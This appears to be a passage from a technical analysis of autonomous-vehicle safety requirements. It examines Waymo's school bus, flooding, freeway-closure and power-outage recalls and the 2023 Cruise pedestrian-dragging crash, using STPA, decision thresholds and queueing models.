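Suppose, for illustration, that agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time.

| Probability of active signals before asking | Probability after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the car calculated a 90 per cent probability that it had stopped for an active school bus and the agent disagreed, there would still be about a one in six chance that the bus was active. To reduce that chance to below 1 per cent, agents would have to be wrong no more than about once in 1,000 answers. The real chance could be higher than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the car's difficulties. If low sun or a bad viewing angle makes the bus hard for the car to identify, the same images may also mislead the agent.

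A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends a car past children rather than making passengers wait briefly behind a bus that isn't loading anyone. A specification could therefore let one agent's answer keep the car stationary but require stronger evidence to release it, such as a second agent's agreement or the car's own detection that the stop arm has folded in. This would mean more delay and more work for the agents, whose capacity is limited, as later power cuts and floods showed.

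Uber's specification in Tempe also relied on a person to notice what the car did not handle. In Austin, the agent intervened promptly but made things worse. Human error was foreseeable in both cases, so attributing the pass to the agent's answer does not settle whether the specification was adequate. If Waymo's documents allowed a car to pass a stopped school bus after a single unverified "No", the pass resulted from a specification insufficiency triggered by the agent's mistake. If they required a further check that the car or the agent skipped, the fault was in the execution.

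NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this nearly six weeks earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at school buses, the criteria the ADS or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed, and how Waymo designs the agents' interface.

### Passes after the fix

The January incident is one of several that fit the recalled defect poorly or not at all.

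| Event | What the car did | Fit with the recalled defect |
|---|---|---|
| November, after Waymo's letter of the 5th | Five passes in Austin | Possible, because some cars did not get the fix until the 17th |
| December, Austin | Drove past the bus, then stopped briefly and drove off | Poor, because the car did not wait first |
| 12 January, Austin | Stopped, asked, and drove on after a "No" | Poor, because the answer came between the stop and the pass |

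In the December event, which WSMV described from bus camera video, the car stopped only after it had passed the bus. It may have detected the signals too late, which would be a performance insufficiency, or it may have misjudged where it had to stop. The video alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The NTSB's investigation also includes an event on 14 January, when a car passed a bus on a special-needs route, but the preliminary report does not describe how the car behaved.

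On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which examines whether a completed recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). In its opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA stated that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

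The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though a majority of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, whereas nearly a year, including roughly 35 weeks of school, passed between the fix and the query. If, hypothetically, NHTSA had identified 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60 per cent. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual change.

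Austin's count also suggests that the fix helped but left some passes that the conflict between the two aims does not explain. The count rose from 19 to 24 in the eight weeks between 20 November and mid-January, or about 0.6 a week compared with 1.5 before. The winter holidays account for part of that fall in the rate.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If Austin's cameras and police have worked as before, this is good evidence of a real change. At the autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30 in Austin alone over the roughly 20 school weeks since March. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation. A better measure would be the number of passes, cited or not, divided by the number of stopped school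 buses the fleet has encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, and Waymo's monitoring should be able to supply the number of passes.

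## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023, and hazard analysis of "pull over"

In Austin, a Waymo car requested help from a remote agent and waited for the answer. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. It also requested help, but it started to pull over without waiting for an answer and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise had designed the pull-over manoeuvre to get the car out of other people's way.

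The most detailed technical account comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the causes. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report, partly redacted, with California's utilities regulator as an appendix to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of how the company had dealt with the authorities.

### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. Both set off when the light turned green. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

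| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops there, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) before the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
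| −0.25 | The ADS sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car | |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotations and begins to stop | |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

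The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi stopped with its left rear wheel on her legs. A side camera had shown her lower legs since the impact, but the ADS neither classified nor tracked them. The check that ended the dragging was meant to detect faults in the car, not people. Without it, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

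Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need more than a second to react to a hazard and about another second to brake. It also thought the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough to avoid her, since the Nissan had hit her two seconds before that.

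The ADS was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either would get in its own way, not whether they might hit each other. Koopman adds that the robotaxi accelerated throughout the pedestrian's crossing of its lane, although California law tells drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. These arguments concern the first impact. On the dragging, Exponent was unequivocal that an alert human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

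### The rule about clearing the lane

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. The two relevant responses were an emergency stop, after which the car stays put, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulls over to the edge of the road. Cruise blacked out the tables that matched collisions to responses, so outsiders can't quote the exact rule. Judging by what the car did, the rule was something like "after a less severe collision, the vehicle shall clear the lane".

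Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the post-collision manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". This aim is sensible because another driver can run into a stopped car, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained for months about robotaxis getting in their way. Koopman suspects that this criticism led Cruise to make its cars move at once, although the published reports give no reason beyond reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal.

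The rule is safe only if moving the car hurts nobody, so it relies on an assumption such as "after a side impact, nobody is under the car or in front of it". Stopping in the lane relies instead on the assumption that a stationary car endangers nobody.

According to Exponent's report, the software treated everything it hit, other than motor vehicles and large objects, as a vulnerable road user. It therefore handled the object it had just struck as a possible pedestrian, but the rule still let the car drive off because the software had placed the impact on the car's side.

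### The errors that triggered it

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the car's second movement was the software's error about where the impact had occurred. The software inferred the location of an impact from where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the last track placed her beside the car. If the software had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop.

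A map error contributed to the dragging. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to pull over. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the ADS did not treat the position as a proper stopping place. The robotaxi therefore tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian.

Judged by this crash alone, the case for a performance insufficiency is strong, because the car would have stayed where it was if every part had worked as Cruise intended. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so Koopman stresses functional insufficiencies.

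The rule would be dangerous even with perfect detection, however. Suppose a robotaxi turns right and its side knocks over a cyclist, who falls in front of the rear wheel. The software correctly reports a side impact, and a rule that responds to side impacts by pulling over then drives the wheel over the cyclist. Cruise's redacted tables may have contained an exception for this case, but no published source mentions one. The Cruise incident most plausibly involved a multiple-point insufficiency, in which a poor estimate of the impact's location led to serious harm because the rule let the car move based on that estimate alone. In the Tempe crash, too, a design rule had made an ordinary weakness in classification far more dangerous.

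### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which no component fails. The standard guide is by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*. The method has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough.
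2. **Model the control structure.** They draw who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming back up.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They ask of each command when it would cause a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They look for reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a vehicle might not carry out a safe one.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed; give it when it is harmful; give it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or continue it for too long or end it too soon.

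The last step uses the *process model*, which is the controller's internal picture of whatever it controls. In an example by Thomas (2024), a computer switches off a spacecraft's thrusters in mid-air because its process model wrongly has the craft on the ground, although the program responds correctly to that false information. An unstated assumption in a behaviour requirement often becomes a similar entry in the process model, one that nothing checks.

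### "Pull over" in a table

For behaviour after a collision, the losses are injury to a person and delay to traffic or emergency services. Two hazards lead to them:

- **H1:** the car moves while a person is under it, touching it or in its path.
- **H2:** the car stands in a traffic lane, where others may hit it or need to get past.

The ADS is the controller and commands the motor, brakes and steering. Its feedback comes from cameras, lidar, wheel sensors and whatever detects the impact. Remote assistance sits above the ADS and receives video. Drawing this structure already reveals a weakness, because the lidar has blind areas close to the car, where a person would be after a collision.

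| How "pull over" can be unsafe | Example | Hazard | In San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | After a light bump between two cars, the robotaxi stays in a fast lane and a lorry hits it | H2 | No |
| Given | A person is under the car | H1 | Yes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car moves before anyone has established where the person is | H1 | Yes, 0.05 seconds after stopping |
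| Kept up too long or ended too soon | The car keeps pulling although a wheel is spinning against resistance | H1 | Yes, for five seconds |

The top row matters as much as the others, because it rules out the easy answer that the car should never move after a crash. A usable requirement has to state when moving is acceptable. One version might read:

**After a collision, the vehicle shall remain stationary, switch on its hazard lights and contact remote assistance. It may pull over only if:**

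1. it is not already in an acceptable place to stop, judged by its sensors as well as its map;
2. it has located everyone it was tracking nearby in the ten seconds before the impact, and none of them is under the car, touching it or in its path (a person it has lost counts as under the car);
3. it hit only a vehicle or a fixed object, or somebody at the scene has checked underneath; and
4. a remote agent has watched the video of the impact and agreed.

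**While pulling over, it shall keep to walking pace and stop at once if a wheel slips or the car meets unexpected resistance.**

In San Francisco, the lost track, the possible pedestrian and the lack of an agent's answer would each have kept the car still. The wait for an agent need not have been long, since remote assistance connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car had begun to pull over by the time the agents' screens showed the first video. One agent later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, so an agent would very probably have told the car to stay put.

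The new requirement is also a trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that one collision in 1,000 leaves somebody under or in front of the car, and that each wait blocks a lane for one minute. Preventing one dragging would then mean about 17 hours of blocked lane across 1,000 collisions. Most people would accept that, but they might hesitate if each wait were half an hour. The wait depends on staffing at the remote centre, so staffing is part of the requirement's domain knowledge.

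The rule still assumes that the radio link survives the crash and that the agent is right, which Waymo's agent in Austin was not. It also needs exceptions for a car that is on fire or standing on a railway crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a related proposal to the UN's working group, to allow for cases in which a car has to move after a collision before anyone can verify that its ADS still works. Verifying the ADS is separate from checking for people under the car, and a car could pass either check and fail the other.

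### The hindsight objection

Anyone who has read about the crash can fill in the table quickly, but it is much less certain that Cruise's engineers would have done so in 2022. Some of Cruise's staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" when they discussed why the software had lost track of the pedestrian. A full analysis of an ADS also covers a great many commands, each of which produces several rows. Somebody has to decide which rows to spend money on, and could easily have marked "a person is under the car" as "very unlikely".

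Part of this objection can be answered, because the table doesn't depend on the bizarre chain of events. An analyst can ask where a person might be after a car has hit them without imagining a pedestrian thrown over a Nissan, and under the car is one of the obvious answers. STPA works backwards from the hazard, so analysts can find an unsafe command without predicting the events that lead to it. Cruise's engineers had specified an emergency stop for some collisions, so someone evidently understood that driving on can be dangerous. NHTSA had also made behaviour after a crash one of 12 priority safety elements in its voluntary guidance from 2017.

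The reply is weaker for other parts of the table. The row about the spinning wheel comes straight from the crash data, and few analysts would probably have written it beforehand. The same is true of the clause about checking the map. A fair test would give the original requirement to engineers who had never heard of the crash, have some use STPA and others their usual method, and count how many in each group identified the risk of a trapped pedestrian. Without such a test, the worked table shows that STPA can express the flaw, but not that analysts using it would have found the flaw before the crash.

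It is also possible that Cruise had found the flaw and accepted it. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, writes that nobody outside the company knows whether it was tracking the risk. If it was, a better method of finding hazards would have changed nothing, because the failure was in how the company weighed the risk.

### STPA in studies of automated driving

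Researchers have applied STPA to automated vehicles for years. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) combined it with the standard for malfunctions, arguing that STPA finds more causes than traditional techniques and that many of them involve no failure. Khastgir and colleagues later extended it to generate test scenarios for the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. Liao and colleagues used it to study human error when a Level 3 system hands over to its driver. *UniSTPA* (2025), which reviews this work, criticises most studies for covering only single modules of conventional systems. It proposes a version for end-to-end driving, in which one learned system does everything from sensing to steering.

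The most relevant recent study is *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* by Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), because it also analyses a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, in this case a hard swerve around an obstacle when braking is not enough. In their view, neither STPA nor the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 describes how a dangerous situation develops into a loss. They add a state machine, a model that moves between defined states such as "hazard detected" and "manoeuvre under way", and use it to generate tests.

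For a T-junction, they ran 1,880 simulations with different speeds, road friction and times to collision. Swerving avoided the collision in 81 per cent of cases and cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with braking alone. They report that their tests covered all the hazards and unsafe control actions they had identified, while traditional methods covered 1 per cent or less.

That figure measures coverage of their own list, so it does not account for unsafe actions missing from it. Two features of the model would also have hidden the problem in San Francisco. Arab and colleagues assume that the car's perception can determine whether a hazard is present, which Cruise's software failed to do after the impact. Their state machine also treats an accident as a final state, but some of the worst harm in San Francisco began after the car had hit the pedestrian and stopped.

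In March 2025, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a best practice that divides a crash into five stages and focuses on the one immediately after impact. AVSC (2025) includes recommendations on how the vehicle should decide what to do and how developers should evaluate its behaviour.

### The recall and the end of Cruise

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) defines the defect as pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", which might happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise stated would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

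This wording presents the event as a departure from what Cruise wanted, and so as a detection problem. But the same subsystem detected collisions and chose the response, and Cruise did not disclose which function it had changed. If the company only improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, the cyclist under the rear wheel would still be at risk. Cruise fixed the requirement if it also prevented the car from moving whenever the car might have hit a person.

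Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. At that rate, a fleet that covered 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions annually.

Koopman's recommendations go further than the recall. He argues that after a crash, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even under public pressure to clear the road. He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, because a person in the car would probably have prevented the dragging.

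Cruise collapsed mainly because of its conduct after the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise tried to play the full video to regulators that day but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, though it found no proof of intent to mislead. Koopman advises treating the firm's account as the version most favourable to Cruise, which paid for it.

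California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted its driverless cars elsewhere two days later. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. The pedestrian reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

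NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which were collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations, with no version of its ADS left on public roads.

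## Flooded roads, closed freeways and dark traffic lights: assumptions about the state of the road

Cruise's pull-over rule relied on an assumption about where one injured person was. An assumption about the road, such as "this lane is open", applies to every car using that lane, and when the assumption is false, cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis encountered three conditions that can make such assumptions false: traffic lights without power, a flooded road and closed freeway lanes.

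### Stopping in traffic or entering the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove at reduced speed into a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, TTNews reported. The speed limit there was 40 mph. Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, which risks a loss of control.

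The car kept going after it had detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so any explanation of why the car kept going is an inference.

The most likely explanation is a trade-off between two dangers. Deep water can make a car uncontrollable, but if the car stops in its lane, another driver may run into it, especially in heavy rain. If the robotaxi reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 mph. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 27 metres, which many drivers don't keep. If the robotaxi detects the water from 90 metres away, it can brake gently, at 2 m/s², and give the driver behind more time. But it then has to judge the depth from that distance, and its sensors mostly detect the surface.

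Let q be the probability that the water is impassable, W the harm to expect from entering impassable water, and S the harm to expect from stopping. Stopping is the better choice if

**q > S/W**

Suppose stopping leads to a serious crash once in 2,000 times and entering impassable water does so once in 20. The car should then stop if it estimates the chance of impassable water at more than 1 per cent. If poor visibility makes stopping ten times as dangerous, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Slowing without stopping is sensible for a shallow puddle, but if the water is deep, the car still ends up in it, after becoming an obstacle for the traffic behind.

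In its filing, Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the software's response depended on the speed of the road and that the developers were worried about stopping in fast traffic. If so, they balanced that risk badly against the risk of entering the water, and the event resulted from a specification insufficiency. But the filing is also compatible with a performance insufficiency, in which the specification required the car to stop for impassable water and the car underestimated the depth.

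### Freeway lanes that were closed

The evidence is more direct for freeway construction zones. In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles because they could enter these zones and continue at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events.

In Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

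Waymo attributed the May events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or a failure to recognise the closure. The first cause is a specification insufficiency. Suppose a car comes up behind a stalled vehicle and the neighbouring lane is empty because workers have closed it. If the car's rules rank avoiding the stalled vehicle above staying out of the closed lane, it will drive through the cones even if it has recognised them. The second cause is a performance insufficiency. Because Waymo wrote "and/or", outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

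The software update addressed both causes by improving the recognition of construction zones and giving them a more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone. This third change is valuable because it requires less certainty. A car that missed every sign on the way in can still protect the workers by slowing down if it later detects that it may be in the zone.

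The events also came in clusters, with five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well notice the cones, but the cars in a fleet follow the same rules, so one after another can enter the same closure until someone intervenes.

### Traffic lights without power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and people filmed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

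The cars had a rule for dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request a "confirmation check", which a human answers, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule usually worked. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

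Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Asking when in doubt seems like the safe choice for any single car, but it relies on the assumption that somebody will answer soon, which depends on how many other cars are asking.

A small example with invented numbers shows how quickly the assumption can fail. A fleet has 600 cars, and each asks for help once an hour on average. That makes 10 requests a minute, which keep five agents busy if each request takes 30 seconds. The company employs eight agents, who can answer 16 requests a minute. A car then waits less than two seconds on average, according to Erlang C, the standard formula for such queues.

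Requests still bunch by chance, and more than 16 arrive in about one minute out of 37. But they average out over longer periods. As long as the cars' problems are independent, the chance of more than 160 requests in a given ten minutes is less than one in ten million. The manager has good reason to think eight agents are plenty.

Then the power fails in a district where 200 of the cars are driving. Each reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them, so it now asks every ten minutes instead of every hour. These cars send 20 requests a minute and the 400 cars elsewhere send nearly 7 more, but the agents can still answer only 16. The backlog grows until so many cars are stopped waiting for answers that the rest send no more than 16 requests a minute.

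| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, but cars ask at 1 in 20 dark signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute before any backlog | 10 | 27 | 12 |
| Average wait for an agent | Under 2 seconds | About 9 minutes | About 4 seconds |
| Cars waiting or receiving help at any moment | 5 | About 150 | 7 |

About 55 of the 150 stationary cars are outside the dark district. An agent would normally solve their ordinary problems at once, but they are in the same queue as the other cars. To keep up with all 27 requests a minute, the company would need at least 14 agents, six more than it employs for an ordinary day, and a larger power cut would require more.

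The real situation was probably worse than such a model suggests, because some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology at Stanford University, pointed this out in a commentary. Agents might have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival could tell a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

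Waymo's remedy resembles the last column of the table. The company announced software updates that give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". This reduces the number of requests without adding staff. A company could also let one agent confirm the outage for a whole district.

Fewer checks also mean less protection against a car's own mistakes. A signal may seem dark because glare or a lorry hides it, and a car that wrongly treats a red light as a four-way stop may drive into crossing traffic. A report of an outage makes it much more likely that the signal really is dark, but some junctions in the district may still have power. An agent could catch some of these mistakes, although agents make mistakes too, as Waymo's school bus case showed.

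The four-way-stop rule also assumes that nobody is directing traffic. During the power cut in San Francisco, police officers directed traffic at some intersections. Waymo later recalled its software over its response to manual traffic control, after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

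### Narrowing the operating conditions

In both the flooding and the construction-zone recalls, Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the ODD. For flooding, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. For construction zones, it restricted freeway driving (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

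The great advantage of such a restriction is speed. Waymo applied the flood restriction to every affected car on the day of the event, four days before its safety board decided on a recall. Developers do not have to find the cause first or write new software that might introduce another flaw. The same is true of the pause that Austin's school district requested.

Pausing operations reduces the service available to passengers. Electrek (2026) reported in May that Waymo was only then about to resume operations in San Antonio after reviewing its flood monitoring. Before the freeway pause, Waymo's service included freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Without freeways, many trips take longer and move onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions, so part of the risk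 may move there too.

A restriction also works only if the operator can recognise or forecast the condition. Suppose a road floods for 10 hours a year, and a forecast flags 200 hours as risky, including 9 of those 10. By keeping its cars off the road for those 200 hours, the operator removes 90 per cent of their exposure to floods but loses 191 hours when the road was passable. To cover the tenth hour, it might have to keep them off for 1,000 hours. Even then, a burst water main could cause a flood that no weather forecast would predict.

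This helps to explain why Waymo stopped using freeways when the problem was construction zones. A rule to avoid closed lanes would have required the vehicles to recognise them, which they had just failed to do. Freeways are marked on the map and don't change overnight. The harder a dangerous condition is to recognise, the more harmless driving the operator has to exclude along with it. Road agencies' schedules could narrow the exclusion for planned closures, such as those in Phoenix, but not for a lane that police close after a crash.

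Power cuts are even harder to handle because they come without warning, while cars are in the middle of trips. Even if dark signals are declared outside the ODD, cars already in the district would still need a rule for getting to a safe place to stop, and the way there may lead through several dark junctions.

### Whether permanent fixes followed

Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy for driving onto flooded roads. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished the remedy.

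Waymo later introduced a permanent remedy for construction zones, but it was not enough. The company started installing the new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It started resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by the end of July freeway service was back in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

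*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites new recall documents that list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. That same week, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, in which officers slow all lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and required Waymo to demonstrate an effective correction before returning, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

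Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States and filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is again to stay off freeways. Claims Journal reported in late November that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

As with the school bus fix, the June update may have lowered the rate of failure, but nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances", which suggests that the later closures differed from those in May. The May incidents, in which cars drove through cones, had already differed from those in April, when cars drove past ramp signs. If each repair covers mainly the kind of closure that caused the last incident, the number of remaining kinds matters more than how good any one repair is.

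### Crossing conditions with behaviours

Developers can look for such conditions before release by systematically varying the road, the weather and the infrastructure. They often start with the six-layer model from the German research project PEGASUS. Its layers are road geometry; road furniture and rules; temporary modifications such as construction; moving objects; environmental conditions; and digital information. Developers list possible values for each layer, combine them and test the car in the resulting scenarios.

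Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, add what the car must be able to do under those conditions. The three work at Torc Robotics, a developer of automated trucks. They list 21 behaviours, eight for highways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs, and cross each with the six layers:

**S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, with ω ∈ Ω₁ × … × Ω₆**

Here b is a behaviour, each Ω is the set of possible values for one layer, and ω is a combination of one value from each layer. The symbol ⊗ means that the developers adapt the behaviour's starting conditions and pass criteria to ω. The result S is a family of test scenarios.

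In their worked example, b is a lane change and ω is a three-lane highway at night, in rain, with a road friction of 0.6 and another car cutting into the target lane. The automated vehicle changes lanes because there is an obstacle ahead. It meets the requirement if it keeps a large enough gap, limits its sideways acceleration and settles in the centre of the new lane within 3 seconds. The required gap is 20 per cent larger than in good conditions, a figure chosen for illustration.

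With such a grid, a team has to consider combinations it might otherwise skip, and would naturally ask what "Traffic Signal Compliance" means when the signal has no power. But none of the 21 behaviours refers specifically to a closed lane, floodwater or a dark signal, and a vehicle could satisfy the nearest ones and still have the problems Waymo's vehicles had.

| Condition | Layer | Nearest listed behaviour | How a car could pass and still cause harm |
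|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lane | Environmental conditions | Lane Keeping | It stays neatly centred as it drives into the water |
| Closed lane | Temporary modifications | Lane Change | It avoids an obstacle by merging smoothly into the closed lane |
| Dark signals | Road furniture and rules | Traffic Signal Compliance | It stops and asks for confirmation, and so do hundreds of others |

The second row is close to the worked example, with cones added. Shinde and colleagues require that "geometry and signage" permit the lane change, so a careful team would probably extend this to cones. But the team would have to think of this itself, because multiplying the layers produces new combinations without producing new pass criteria.

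The number of combinations is also a problem. With only five values per layer, 21 behaviours produce 328,125 scenarios. Shinde and colleagues mention combinatorial coverage as a more tractable approach. A team can cover every pair of values, including each behaviour with each condition, in as few as 105 tests. These pairs would include a flooded lane on a fast road, the pair that matters in the flooding recall. Pairwise tests could miss the May closures if those required a freeway, cones and another hazard together. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 525 tests, which is still feasible in simulation.

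Combining listed values does not cover a value that nobody has listed. A team might list cones, barriers and closure signs under temporary modifications but never think of a traffic break, in which moving police cars close the road without any of them. Records of past road closures, floods and power cuts would make the lists longer, but not complete. Shinde and colleagues call their taxonomy illustrative and acknowledge that there is no published measure of how much of a behaviour specification a set of tests covers. They also leave out transitions between behaviours, such as when a car stops following its lane and starts searching for a way around the water.

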